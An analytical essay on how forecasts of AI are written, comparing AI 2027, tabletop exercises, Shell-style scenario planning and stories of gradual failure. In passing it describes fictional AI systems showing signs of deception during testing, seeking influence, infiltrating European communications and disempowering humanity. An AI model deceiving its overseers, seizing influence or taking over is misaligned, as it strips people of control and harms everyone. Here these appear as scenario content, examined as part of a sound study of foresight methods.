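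The team also recommends asking whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. Countries that sign a treaty to stop racing, for example, will probably look for ways out of it. The AI Futures Project says its exercises help with this, because each player pursues the goals of an assigned role. One reader objected that leaders often act from ego or whim, as with tariffs. The AI Futures Project replied that the question is only a check. It counts against a plan if a president must act against his interests, but a good argument that he will do so anyway can answer that concern.

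Applied strictly, this check makes decisive moments harder to justify. People who follow the incentives of their position will do much the same as anyone else in it, so individuals have less to decide. *AI 2027* doesn't explain why the committee's two votes differ, and by this standard it should. Either the members' incentives were almost evenly balanced, or somebody acted against their incentives.

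The method can also undervalue measures that work slowly. The essay considers legal liability, which would make AI companies pay for the harm they cause, and places it in the autumn of *AI 2027*, where it doesn't help resolve OpenBrain's dilemma over Agent-4. But liability would have had most of its effect earlier, through insurers' terms and lawyers' warnings, and might have changed what kind of system OpenBrain had by autumn. The team grants that liability could have prevented some risky releases, and that a modest measure can be worthwhile without changing the final outcome. Still, analysts who test policies by inserting them into an emergency meeting will tend to prefer policies that the people at the meeting can order.

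### What the team admits it costs

A scenario follows one path and doesn't mark which parts its writers are confident about. The team notes that it would be awkward to write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI". Readers also can't tell which details matter, and may argue about the ones that don't. A busy official can scan a list of principles faster than a story. Writers can also grow more confident as they add detail, while still confused about whatever they skipped.

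The team considers anchoring perhaps the biggest risk. People who have worked out one future in detail may prepare for that one and neglect the rest, and psychologists have found that events seem more likely when they are easy to imagine. The proposed remedies are footnotes, outside reviewers, policies that would work in many possible futures, and more scenarios with different starting points, which is closer to how corporate planners work. The team compares a written scenario to a builder's blueprint, which a client can reasonably require before hiring a firm but shouldn't treat as enough reason to hire it.

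Exercises share the main weakness of written scenarios, because each run follows only one path. A player who watched the President give way will remember that better than the die roll that might have gone differently. Twenty-five runs should show some of the variation, but a scenario based on them has to leave most of it out.

### Who has no seat

Another reader commenting on the essay argued that every scenario implicitly sets who may decide and who can overrule them. In an exercise, the list of roles does this before play begins. It seldom includes voters, judges, companies' customers or the many managers who determine how fast AI spreads through ordinary workplaces. In RAND's exercises, the public was a topic of discussion rather than a role, and only two of the four groups chose to discuss it. Those groups worried about panic in the first turn and about people acting against the AI on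 their own in the second.

Some of these absent people would be easy to add. A player could speak for an electorate, or a die roll could settle an election. A judge is harder to add because lawsuits are slow. If each round covers three months, a three-year lawsuit needs twelve rounds, or six hours of play at Adler's pace. Customers are harder still, because a player who represents ten million of them can declare a boycott in one sentence, while real customers would struggle to organise one. If the facilitator controls them instead, they become a number in the next update. Intelligence Rising already does something like this with "world chaos", a single score for the instability that AI causes. A rule could handle slow adoption in the same way, for instance by letting no more than one firm in twenty switch to a new system each turn, whatever the players order.

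Sentient Futures, which works on the welfare of animals and other sentient beings, adapted the *AI 2027* exercise to include a wider range of roles. In Warsaw in September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement played meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, campaigners, donors and the media, as well as governments and AI companies. The scenario began in January 2029, and the game ran for four rounds over three hours.

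The new players had little control over how the game ended. The American government banned cultivated meat by executive order in the first round, and the industry there never recovered. Vegan employees at an AI company went on strike over its work for farms and won, but after AGI arrived and made them replaceable, the government ordered the company to fire them. By the last turn, the United States and China were close to a world war, as they had been at the end of the group's earlier runs. Participants found that there was no time for ordinary campaigning to work.

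The game may have ended this way because great powers really would push everyone else aside. But it also kept the original's race, pace and short rounds, which could have produced the same ending whoever was playing. The organisers said that next time they would make players direct more of their actions at animals and fewer at the AI race.

Public preferences defeated players twice in the game. Campaigners across Africa failed to turn shoppers against chicken from a Chinese system of AI-run farms, because the chicken was cheap and easy to buy. A government plan to shift China towards chicken failed because people were attached to pork. Sentient Futures lists neither the shoppers nor the pork-eaters among the roles, so an exercise can evidently give such people influence without giving them a player.

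### Telling the two explanations apart

Exercises probably explain much of the cast of *AI 2027*, particularly its unnamed office-holders. They don't explain as well why the text splits at a vote, since RAND includes a similar committee but never makes the outcome depend on it. Comparing the role lists and notes from the 25 exercises with the first draft of the scenario would show which came first.

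A new experiment could test this better. Analysts would play one exercise and record every move. Before any writing began, each player would divide 100 points among the causes of the outcome, including conditions such as how far behind the rival was. The same analysts would then write both a story and a RAND-style report, half of them starting with the story and half with the report. If both texts gave a vote taken during the exercise about as much weight as the players did, its importance would have come from the exercise. If the players gave the vote 15 points, the report mentioned it in a list and the story made everything depend on it, the extra emphasis would have come from the story form.

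That experiment would miss any bias in the game itself. The analysts could look for such bias by replaying the game from the vote, twenty times with the result reversed and twenty times with the original result but with the rival two years behind instead of two months. If reversing the vote changed the ending in three games and moving the rival changed it in twelve, that would be evidence against putting the fork at the vote. To test the choice of characters, another group would have to play from the same opening, with the facilitator controlling the president and the chief executives while the players took the roles of an insurer, a judge, a union leader and a hospital's purchasing manager.

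## How does Shell-style scenario planning treat people and their choices?

Players make the decisions in a tabletop exercise, and characters make them in *AI 2027*, but the planners at Royal Dutch Shell left the decisions to the reader. Their stories described a world that Shell's managers couldn't control, without saying what Shell should do about it. If forecasters can write about AI in the same way, then they put presidents and committee votes into their scenarios by choice.

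### Rain that has already fallen

Shell-style scenario planning begins with a decision somebody has to make, which planners call the focal question. For Shell in the early 1970s, it was roughly whether to go on ordering tankers and building refineries as if demand for oil would keep growing. Planners find the question by interviewing managers about what puzzles or worries them. These interviews commonly open by asking managers which three questions they would put to an oracle, according to the former Shell planner Kees van der Heijden in *Scenarios, Strategy, and the Strategy Process*.

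The planners then sort the driving forces, such as demand, technology and government policy, by how much anyone can know about them. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, uses a flood to explain this. Once heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, the water will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later, and Benares two days after that. Wack calls such consequences predetermined elements. The critical uncertainties are the forces whose outcomes are still undetermined and matter enough to separate one future from another.

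The planners build two to four contrasting futures around these uncertainties and give each a memorable name. In a second article that year, Wack recommended three: the future managers already expected, with an explanation of where it was fragile, and two that challenged it.

Wack had learned this from a failure at Shell's French company, where he crossed two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and whether France would open up its oil market, to get four futures. The managers already knew about both uncertainties, so the exercise gave them only obvious strategies that contradicted one another. Crossing two uncertainties has since become one of the most common ways to make scenarios, so Wack's complaint applies to much of what planners now do.

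Finally, the managers test their plans against the scenarios. Van der Heijden compares a plan to a model aircraft and the scenarios to conditions in a wind tunnel. An engineer wants to know whether the aircraft can land in a crosswind, however often crosswinds occur. Van der Heijden therefore refuses to name a most likely scenario, and calls experts' probabilities for one-off events untestable, arbitrary and meaningless. This seems too strong. Although a single probability can't be checked, a forecaster who has given several hundred can be checked against what happened. A company with a limited budget also needs some idea of how likely each scenario is.

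### The decision outside the story

Van der Heijden gives the example of a multinational company in South Africa in the early 1990s, under heavy pressure to leave. The company listed four options: withdraw, carry on as before, make only short-term investments, or invest for the long term. The managers then used a grid, with a row for each option and a column for each of four possible futures for the country, to judge how every option would fare in every future.

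The columns contain what everyone else does, and the rows contain what the company might do. Davis (2002), who led Shell's scenario team at the time, describes the subject of business scenarios as "a world one does not control" in *Scenarios as a Tool for the 21st Century*. Mechanical Dolphin's notes on one of Wack's lectures, in *This is Wack*, define scenarios as a way of ordering one's perceptions of the environments in which one's decisions might play out.

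*AI 2027* puts the committee's choice and the conditions outside its control into the same story. The committee picks one of two options, and the reader finds out what follows. A real member of such a committee would get no help with other options, such as letting Agent-4 go on working but keeping it away from the design of its successor. A Shell planner writing for that person would have described a few courses that China, the rival companies and the public might take, and left the committee's own choice out of the scenarios.

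This only works if the reader has little control over the columns. That was roughly true of one company in South Africa, but it wouldn't be true of an American president reading about how governments treat AI companies. Shell itself didn't keep strictly to the division. According to a commemorative history (Shell, 2013), its early scenario work included choices the company could make to reduce the impact of an oil crisis.

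### Why Iran would raise its price

The forces in Shell's most famous scenarios were mostly governments with motives. Wack's team first gave top management a set of global scenarios that differed in growth rates and oil taxes, but the managers could not use them. The planners then studied the oil producers, the consumers and the companies one at a time, as what Wack calls "the characters on the stage".

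Shell's planners expected Iran's reserves to grow for about five years and then shrink, so its government would do better to sell less oil for more money. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, and oil in the ground would keep its value better than money in a bank. Indonesia, with a large population, could have spent the income but lacked the reserves. No country had both enough oil to meet the expected demand and a good reason to pump it, so prices would have to rise.

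Iran and Saudi Arabia are collective characters here, as much as OpenBrain is. Wack even gave the Japanese a national psychology, expecting them to be especially anxious about imports and to assume that foreign oil companies would look after their home countries first. But the argument has no decisive moment, because any Iranian government would face the same calculation, no matter who attended the meeting. Wack writes that in Iran's position "we would behave the same way."

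Shell's 1972 scenarios were better on direction than on timing. They put the disruption in 1975, when the producers were due to renegotiate their price agreement. War broke out in October 1973, Arab governments imposed an embargo, and the crisis came about two years early. Although pressure on supplies had built up for years, a few governments' wartime decision set the date. An oil company can live with a two-year error, but in *AI 2027* the whole passage from the first superhuman coder to superintelligence takes nine months. Most accounts of Shell's success come from Shell and people who worked there, who may remember the scenario that came true better than the others.

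Wack's team used probabilities when it needed them. To challenge managers who expected business as usual, it described a future with plenty of oil and listed the three miracles this would require. Explorers would have to find enough oil in every region, producers would have to pump as much as consumers wanted, and there could be no war or accident, because nobody would have spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding enough at 30% for each region. If there were only three regions and the results in each were independent, the chance of finding enough in all three would be 2.7%.

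The managers enjoyed the presentation, but no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on it. Wack concluded that he had to change how managers pictured their business. In 1973 he drew the future as a river, removed the branch on which nothing went wrong, and compared Shell to a canoeist who hears white water around the bend. According to the Harvard Business Review (2013), Shell had brought in Wack, a former magazine editor, partly to win the attention of its most senior executives. The planners evidently needed a good story too, and they made their audience, Shell, its protagonist.

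Peter Schwartz, who ran Shell's scenario team in the 1980s, borrowed openly from fiction. In *The Art of the Long View* (1991), he recommends trying a set of stock plots on the same driving forces and paying attention to characters. In "Winners and Losers", one side gains what the other loses. In "Challenge and Response", people adapt to one test after another, and in "Evolution", change builds up slowly in one direction. In "Lone Ranger", an individual or a small firm takes on the system.

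The choice of plot affects what an analyst notices, as Hayden White argued about historians. An analyst who treats AI as "Winners and Losers" will track the chips that reach China, while one who treats it as "Evolution" would notice the freight company's copied exemption forms. The bias remains when an analyst tries several plots, but it is easier to see than when a writer uses one plot without naming it.

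### Ostriches, ducks and flamingos

Scenario planners have also written about choices their readers could make. In 1991 and 1992, while South Africans were negotiating the end of apartheid, 22 politicians, trade unionists, business people and academics met at Mont Fleur, near Cape Town, to write scenarios for the next ten years. Adam Kahane, from Shell's planning staff, ran the meetings.

The group organised its four futures around three yes-or-no questions. The first was whether the parties would negotiate a settlement. If they didn't, the result was Ostrich, in which an unrepresentative government stays in power. The second was whether the transition would then be quick and decisive. If it wasn't, the country got Lame Duck, with a weak government and years of delay. The third was whether the new government's policies would be sustainable. If they weren't, the result was Icarus, in which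 the government spends heavily to win popularity and the economy crashes. The country reached Flight of the Flamingos only if all three answers were yes. In that scenario, a divided society rises slowly and together.

Each question was about something that South Africans, including some people in the room, could still influence. Two participants, Trevor Manuel and Tito Mboweni, later became finance minister and governor of the central bank. In a Shell video, Koosum Kalyan recalls that trade unions were soon using scenarios in their own work. It's hard to know how much this mattered, since a finance minister might be careful with money because of the Icarus scenario or because of pressure from the bond market.

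Mont Fleur's branch points depend on human choices, but not on decisive moments. The answer to "Is the transition quick?" would depend on what thousands of people did over several years, at negotiating tables, in townships and in barracks. A writer can therefore make a story turn on human choice without having ten people in a room decide the outcome. *AI 2027* could have branched on whether governments prepared to inspect AI companies before they needed to, which is a choice of the same kind.

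Mont Fleur also supplied the columns in van der Heijden's grid. The multinational company treated the four futures that Manuel and Mboweni had helped to write as conditions to prepare for. A settlement that the politicians could choose was, for the company, a condition outside its control. Similarly, the OpenBrain committee's vote is a choice for its ten members but an outside condition for a hospital in Lyon that runs on OpenBrain's software. Both descriptions are equally accurate, but a writer has to know which reader the story is for.

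### Who acts in Surge?

Shell's *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios* (2025) presents three futures for a world that uses AI. In Surge, AI raises productivity and sets off a wave of economic growth. In Archipelagos, worries about resources, borders and trade hold technology back. Horizon describes what the world would have to do to reach net-zero carbon emissions by 2050.

The scenarios account for AI partly through its effect on economic output. Wood's slides for the set, *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios* (2025), calculate an economy's output as output per worker times the number of workers. AI raises output per worker but reduces the number of workers by displacing people. If it made each worker 20% more productive and put 5% of them out of work, output would rise by 14% (1.2 × 0.95 = 1.14). Richer people then use more energy, and world energy demand in 2050 could be nearly 25% higher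 than in 2024.

The actors in Surge are mostly countries. The United States leads, China keeps manufacturing most of the world's energy equipment, and governments "yield" on the security of hardware and data because growth meets more immediate needs. The scenario doesn't identify any official who gave way or say when it happened. This may be enough detail for an energy company. Someone worried about AI takeover would want to know what the governments gave up and who objected, because a disaster could begin with those concessions.

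People play a more active part in scenarios that have to end well. Shell's *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios* (2026) revises the company's set of scenarios, which includes the spread of equipment to capture carbon dioxide and store it underground. In Surge, an AI boom could lead private companies to spread the equipment faster, while in Horizon, fast and strong government policy does it. Horizon is a normative scenario, meaning its writers fix a desirable outcome and then work out how the world could get there. Shell warns that Horizon's assumptions may be technically possible without being plausible.

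*AI 2040* similarly includes a wise president because it was meant to reach a good outcome, whereas a middling one can come about without any particular person.

### Needed by whom?

One of Shell's key messages in 2025 is that every scenario needs continued investment in oil and gas, currently about $600 billion a year, because fields run down two to three times as fast as demand is likely to fall. Shell doesn't say there who would invest, although it would make some of the investment itself and sell the oil. Elsewhere it says that it does not control whether society succeeds in decarbonising, and that only governments can create the necessary framework. On its blog, Shell (2026) says net zero is no longer a question of whether, only of how soon. A reader could conclude from these statements that the energy transition is nobody's decision.

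Yaakov Garb, Simone Pulver and Stacy VanDeveer argued in *Scenarios in society, society in scenarios* (2008) that modellers had made the calculations in environmental scenarios more and more sophisticated while the storylines stayed simple, and that assumptions about society got into the storylines without much examination. Such assumptions are particularly easy to miss when a storyline describes change in terms of forces. "Demand grows", for example, leaves out the company that advertised and the ministry that built the road.

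Later work on corporate reporting suggests that companies can also choose scenarios that suit them. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Wade and colleagues of the climate scenarios that 24 large Australian companies reported. Most companies gave little detail about how they built the scenarios or what they assumed, and only some showed a definite change in investment, business model or risk management. The assumptions varied so much that investors could hardly compare companies, which left room for companies to pick favourable scenarios.

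Planners have some good replies. A manager can't use a scenario in which the manager's decision is already made. Climate researchers leave new climate policies out of their standard social and economic pathways so that analysts can add one, such as a carbon tax, and see what it changes. Davis separates business scenarios from public-interest ones, which are meant to shape the future. He also reports that Shell used its scenarios to 2020 to explore how people would respond to globalisation, freer markets and new technology, including the rules they might use to resist. But he writes that those three forces "will determine the future", which leaves people able only to react.

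These replies hold as long as someone adds the missing decision back to the scenario. They are weakest when the scenario's readers help create the force it describes. Each AI company can honestly describe the race as outside pressure, because it sees the race as what the other companies are doing. Even excellent scenario workshops could lead every company to plan to go faster if they all treated competition as predetermined.

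### What managers do with scenarios

Wack's two articles are among the most cited in the field, but *Revisiting and extending our understanding of Pierre Wack's the gentle art* (Burt, 2010) found that researchers had done little to test his contribution. A few experiments since the 1990s have studied scenario planning more generally.

Paul Schoemaker, a decision researcher who had worked with Shell's planners, published some of the first experiments on scenario planning in 1993. He asked business students to give ranges for uncertain quantities and found that working with scenarios widened their ranges, which is usually an improvement because most people's ranges are too narrow. In 2013, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported an experiment with management students in which scenario planning reduced the framing effect, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are presented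 as a gain or a loss.

Practitioners responded differently when Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) had experienced people in freight transport judge long-range investments before and after using scenarios. They favoured an investment more after a scenario in which it would be useful and less after one in which it wouldn't, but they did not become less confident in general. Seeing several scenarios moved them towards more flexible options. On this evidence, a single scenario pulls even experts towards whatever would be useful in it, which is a reason to worry about readers who know only one story about AI, even a good one.

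All three studies measured judgements made soon after the exercise. Nobody can rerun a company's next ten years without the scenarios, so the evidence that scenarios improve results comes mostly from case histories. The magazine strategy+business observed that most companies, including Shell, find it hard to base real decisions on the stories they have imagined.

Chermack and colleagues summarise a study by González and Heracleous of NASA's Johnson Space Center, where leaders replaced scenarios about a world shaped by other people with scenarios about where NASA would go. In 2005 the centre's director asked for a twenty-year strategy, and a team from outside the leadership wrote three futures that took account of new commercial and foreign space programmes. The centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote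 their own, organised around destinations, as the centre's strategies had always been.

One of the rejected ideas, that the centre could connect NASA with companies and foreign partners, gradually gained support and led to new alliances. In 2020 a private company flew NASA astronauts to the space station. One of the study's authors had worked at NASA for more than thirty years, and so knew the people well but was hardly a neutral observer. Even so, the leaders' reaction suggests that powerful readers, as well as writers, like stories with protagonists, and that these readers want to be in the story themselves.

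### Ten endings for AI

*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, applies this kind of planning to advanced AI. Its two main variables are whether progress is gradual or fast because AI automates research, and whether development is concentrated under one dominant actor or spread among several. The five scenarios, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, each have two endings.

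The method behind these scenarios involves more than two variables. The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors and kept nine, each framed as a yes-or-no question. One is whether any developer leads its competitors by at least a year. Another is whether the EU and at least 20 countries, including the United States and China, have agreed to binding limits on AI development. Nine such questions have 512 possible sets of answers (2^9). The team removed combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For instance, it ruled out an arms race without automated AI research, which alone removes 128 of the 512. It then grouped the remaining combinations and consulted 20 experts, including Kokotajlo and Lifland from the *AI 2027* team.

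The team made some choices for reasons unrelated to likelihood. It left out futures in which powerful models are free to download and no large-scale misuse follows, because it thought policymakers would learn more from scenarios with misuse. This is reasonable for preparing officials, but readers who judge open models by how many scenarios end badly will get too negative an impression of them. The Centre considered attaching probabilities to its scenarios but decided against it.

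One factor the team dropped was whether a leading company has crossed one of its own safety thresholds without the protections it promised, which in theory should force it to pause. This is very close to OpenBrain's dilemma. The team treated it as an "upstream" factor, one that matters mainly through its effect on later developments, such as who leads and whether countries sign a treaty. It dropped the 2024 American election and a public majority for shutting AI progress down for the same reason, so its variables left out voters, who rarely get a role in exercises either.

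Characters returned as soon as the team began to write. In Plateau, a fictional company called FrontierAI bets on a last enormous training run in 2027. In one ending, the run disappoints, and its chief executive's offhand remark about an "AI winter" makes headlines before investors flee. In the other, the run works, and a rival called OmniAI releases a similar model for anyone to download after a fierce internal debate. A research group breaks the model's safeguards that December. People and companies with motives drive the story except at the branch point, which depends on the result of an experiment rather than anyone's decision.

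The Plateau scenario is also becoming outdated, because it has AI progress stalling by late 2026 and that didn't happen. A planner can drop it and keep the other scenarios, as Wack did in 1973 when he removed the branch of scenarios that events had ruled out.

The UK Government Office for Science built a comparable set of five scenarios for 2030, using five uncertainties: what AI can do, who owns and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how countries get along. The scenarios have titles such as "AI Disrupts the Workforce" and "AI Disappoints". The first title leaves out the employers, who are the ones who dismiss workers. Garb and his colleagues' complaint about storylines would apply here even if the underlying analysis were excellent.

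### The vote as weather

A planner can rewrite *AI 2027*'s 6–4 vote in the same way, as a critical uncertainty about how tightly governments supervise leading AI developers. The planner first needs a reader outside the committee, such as a health minister in a middle-sized country who has to decide how much hospitals should depend on OpenBrain's systems. Two futures are enough to show the method.

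In Loose Rein, companies decide for themselves which AI systems to use internally. In September 2027, OpenBrain's tests find signs of deception. Its managers see the results first, and they argue while work continues. The government gets involved only after a leak, through whatever committee it can assemble in a few weeks. That committee might stop the system or let it run, while the other companies speed up.

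In Resident Inspectors, a fatal accident in 2026 has led the government to station inspectors at every leading developer, as American regulators do at nuclear power plants. If a system produces a suspicious test result, it is suspended until outsiders have examined it. This happens several times a year, mostly because of false alarms. New products arrive late, and foreign rivals gain some ground.

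| The minister's plan | In Loose Rein | In Resident Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Move every hospital to OpenBrain's systems | Cheap and fast, until the company or the government suddenly switches a system off | Repeated interruptions to care |
| Use the systems, but keep staff who can work without them | Costs more, copes with a sudden shutdown | Copes with interruptions |
| Wait five years | Patients miss real improvements | Patients miss less, since new systems arrive late anyway |

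The second plan does tolerably in both futures, and the minister can start on it without knowing how anyone in Washington will vote.

The rewriting also shows how little of the uncertainty *AI 2027* covers. Both of its endings belong to Loose Rein, because a government that had inspectors in September would not have to improvise a committee in October. The two endings differ less from each other than a country that had prepared differs from one that hadn't. Many things could lead a country to prepare, including an accident, a law, a court ruling, or insurers refusing to cover untested systems. A campaigner could work on any of these years in advance.

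But the minister doesn't learn from these scenarios how a country gets from one future to the other, or which official resisted the inspectors. Nobody in Loose Rein is to blame for what happens. Critics have no chain of events from memo to leak to vote in which to look for a weak link, and later readers have few dates against which to grade the forecast. Many people will also assume that the two named futures are equally likely, because neither has a stated probability.

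The most serious omission in Shell-style planning is the takeover itself. None of the minister's three plans would help much if Agent-4's successors disempowered everyone. Shell-style planning assumes that the organisation survives to respond, and van der Heijden remarks that few organisations would plan for a worldwide nuclear war, though one is possible. By the same reasoning, sensible planners at a hospital, a bank and a ministry would each leave out human extinction, and nobody would plan for it. Someone who wants to warn about takeover needs readers with the power to prevent it, and those readers can decide how AI is supervised.

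A writer could still leave the decision out of the story. A scenario for a committee member would include the memo, the doubtful test results and the rival two months behind, and end before the ten members vote.

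## Can a story about slow, spread-out change hold a reader?

Some writers on AI have tried to describe a future that goes wrong although no committee, president or machine decides the outcome. This is harder than writing a scenario that stops just before a committee votes, because readers have no vote to wait for and something else has to keep them reading.

### Patterns instead of scenes

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, contains almost no events. It starts with someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice, and who can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whatever works. Helping Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice is harder, because trial and error won't find the answer. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so Christiano expects it to serve goals that are easy to measure much better than goals that aren't. For instance,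 police forces would improve faster at reducing reported crime than at preventing crime.

He then applies the idea to one institution after another. Companies pursue profit, and eventually make it by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors grow richer on paper while their advisers fool them into thinking that their money is changing the world. By the third example, readers can guess how the fourth will go. The pattern works because most of them have dealt with an organisation that met its targets and got worse.

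Christiano warns that there may be no "discrete point" at which people agree that things have gone wrong. Many people will be getting richer, and sensible people will disagree about whether the world is in good shape. His account therefore lacks the recognition that Aristotle valued highly, in which characters learn the truth just as their fortunes change. This accurately reflects a diffuse process, but it gives readers no date, no place and no particular person who is harmed.

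The second half of the post, about AI systems that seek influence, is more dramatic. Automated systems fail one after another, probably during a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack. Even here, the nearest thing to a scene takes only two sentences, though a novelist could expand it into a chapter. Military leaders give an order, find that it has no effect, and run into the same problem when they try to respond.

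*Gradual Disempowerment*, a longer 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and others, also teaches readers one mechanism and shows it recurring, in this case across the economy, culture and the state. It argues that each has served people partly because it needed them as workers, audiences or taxpayers. If AI can take over those roles, the institutions have less reason to look after anyone.

Both pieces found readers among people who already cared about the subject. Christiano's post received 437 points and 55 comments on the forum LessWrong, and dozens of later posts link to it. The monks of St Gall also had readers who already cared when they wrote about their own floods.

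### The same plot with a different cast

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) does have a plot. Technology companies sell software that can do a manager's job, and firms that don't buy it fall behind. The most automated firms trade more and more with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. They replace their workers, who get generous retirement packages, and switch to digital currencies because the banks are too slow. Their boards can no longer tell whether the firms are serving humanity or appeasing it. Nobody can build a legal case against them, because antitrust law depends on harm to consumers, who are getting very good deals. Eventually the firms use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

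Critch then retells the story with different details, and humanity dies out in every version. In the second, software replaces engineers before managers, and he strikes out the old words and prints the new ones in bold so that readers can see what he has changed. In the third, some banks automate and keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with strict rules have to loosen them or lose importance.

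Critch calls the thing that stays the same a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach its result whichever agents carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people lead at different times, but the group still gets there.

Critch holds readers by varying the story. They stop wondering who will win and start wondering what will stay the same when the cast next changes, so the lack of a decisive person becomes the point of the story. This resembles Morson's sideshadowing in that the alternatives appear on the page, but Critch's alternatives all lead to the same outcome.

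The three versions are weaker evidence than they look. Critch chose the endings as well as the casts, so the versions show that his idea is coherent, but not that real regulators would fail each time. The repetition also tries a reader's patience, and Critch seems to have tired of it too, since the second version skips most of its later part with a note that the details are the same as before.

Critch also has some trouble describing the process without actors. He declines to treat it as an agent, and he warns against looking only at the default "cast" in stories about the future. Yet he writes, with his own quotation marks, that competitive pressure doesn't "care" which jobs go first. The distinction between a process and an agent affects what a reader should do. If the process would carry on without any particular company, shutting one down won't stop it, and somebody has to reduce the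 pressure to compete. Critch thinks the world needs both kinds of measure.

Critch's post had 271 points and 64 comments by 2024. He wrote it for researchers and institutions that already think about existential risk, not for a mass audience.

### A calendar and a crash

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, published in 2021, goes through the coming years one at a time. Readers keep reading to find out what happens next year, and later they can check its predictions against what happened. It stops where Kokotajlo became too confused to continue, which makes it a chronicle in Hayden White's sense, because it puts events in order but has no conclusion.

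It seems never to have had an audience like that of *AI 2027*, but it made Alexander keen to work on the sequel. He told Patel that it was amazing and that it read like a chatbot's summary of the past five years with a couple of hallucinations, though Kokotajlo thought he was overdoing the praise. A chronicle that turns out to be accurate can attract people years later, but that doesn't help its writer when it first comes out.

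The investment research firm Citrini Research wrote an essay that looks back from an imagined June 2028. Its preface, which OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reprints, calls the piece "a scenario, not a prediction" and presents it as the firm's own memo from that month. By then, AI agents have replaced huge numbers of office workers, and consumer spending has collapsed. Readers know from the start that something terrible has happened to the economy, and they read on to find out how.

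The essay's headings describe a mechanism. The headings listed by Askwho Casts AI, a podcast that recorded a reading of the essay, include "When Friction Went to Zero", "From Sector Risk to Systemic Risk" and "The Intelligence Displacement Spiral". None of them mentions a person. The longest part, "The Daisy Chain of Correlated Bets", takes almost 15 of the recording's 57 minutes.

A spiral can hold readers much as a plot does, because each turn leads to the next. Suppose every 100 layoffs reduce spending enough to cause 60 more. Those 60 cause another 36, and so on, until 250 people have lost their jobs. If every 100 layoffs caused 100 more, the layoffs would never stop. Readers can be in suspense about which outcome will happen even though no single person chooses it, and critics can argue over how many more layoffs each 100 would cause.

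Telling a story in retrospect has a drawback that Bernstein called backshadowing. Once readers know about the crash, every earlier event looks like a step towards it, including events that might easily have led nowhere.

Citrini's readers also had a more personal reason to keep reading, since many of them owned shares. According to Askwho Casts AI, the essay ends by returning to February 2026 and treating the crisis as a risk to prepare for. This makes the investor the protagonist, just as Wack made Shell the canoeist who hears white water ahead.

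Citrini published the essay on a Sunday. By Wednesday, Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that, perhaps for the first time, self-published fiction had "partly caused" a fall in share prices. The next day Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reported in Fortune that the essay had gripped Wall Street. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, had replied that the real crisis was ignorance of macroeconomics. It is hard to say how much of the fall the essay caused, because investors had already sold shares in several waves over the previous year amid fears about cheaper Chinese AI, a possible bubble and much else.

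### A witness outside the room

A story can also give readers a character to follow who doesn't steer events. *Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026) follows Caroline Dubois, a 28-year-old French official at the European Commission, and her friend Christian Vogt, who runs an AI company in Silicon Valley. Caroline understands what is coming about a year before most of her colleagues, but the memos she writes change nothing.

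The story opens in March 2031 with Caroline in a Washington bathroom, her hands shaking, while six people down the corridor decide Europe's fate. It then goes back six years, so readers know from the first page that a decisive moment is coming, and the rest of the story leads up to it.

The German edition of *Europe 2031* builds to an odd scene. Europe's leaders have to decide whether to give the United States control of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, side with China, or refuse both. All three choices are bad because Europe has spent five years failing to build anything else to bargain with. Two American officials in the back row wear earpieces connected to an AI that has infiltrated European communications and has access to each leader's secrets. During a break, Caroline tells the Council President that it has to be the Americans, though she suspects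 her advice won't matter. The scene ends without a decision, and she walks back to her hotel.

So the meeting provides the suspense, but most of the explanation is in earlier events, several of which would make poor climaxes. In 2029, for example, the EU votes on using its strongest trade weapon to win better access to American AI, but falls short of the required majority. In 2030 an American AI company buys a failing German carmaker and disguises the sale as a partnership. Christian texts Caroline that the press release uses the word "European" eleven times, and she replies that she counted too.

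Their messages are quick to read and let two people react to events that neither controls. *Europe 2031* also has a running display of computing power. In June 2030 America has 177.4 gigawatts and Europe 14.8, and nine months later the figures are 219.9 and 17.8. A number that changes a little in each chapter may be the simplest way to keep a spread-out process in view. *AI 2027* has a similar panel, which updates as readers move through the text.

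Juijn and colleagues deliberately wrote *Europe 2031* as a story. They explain that reading about AI's impact in the abstract is different from feeling it "in your bones", and they thank the writer Tom Chivers for turning a dry scenario into an engaging story.

They describe the failure as one of "incentives and institutions, not of individuals", but their ending suggests otherwise. In 2034 Caroline tells an AI interviewer that there were no real villains, and that nobody wants to hear this because people need someone to be angry with. The interviewer replies that she is fooling herself. Caroline then says she is furious with America and China, the AI labs, and European leaders, who lacked the courage to risk their careers. By the end she is in tears.

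Her two accounts are compatible, because bad incentives can explain why most politicians did nothing even if one of them could have defied those incentives. But the emotional climax comes in the account that blames people, and readers will probably remember it better than the analysis. Either the writers felt the need for culprits themselves, or they expected their readers to.

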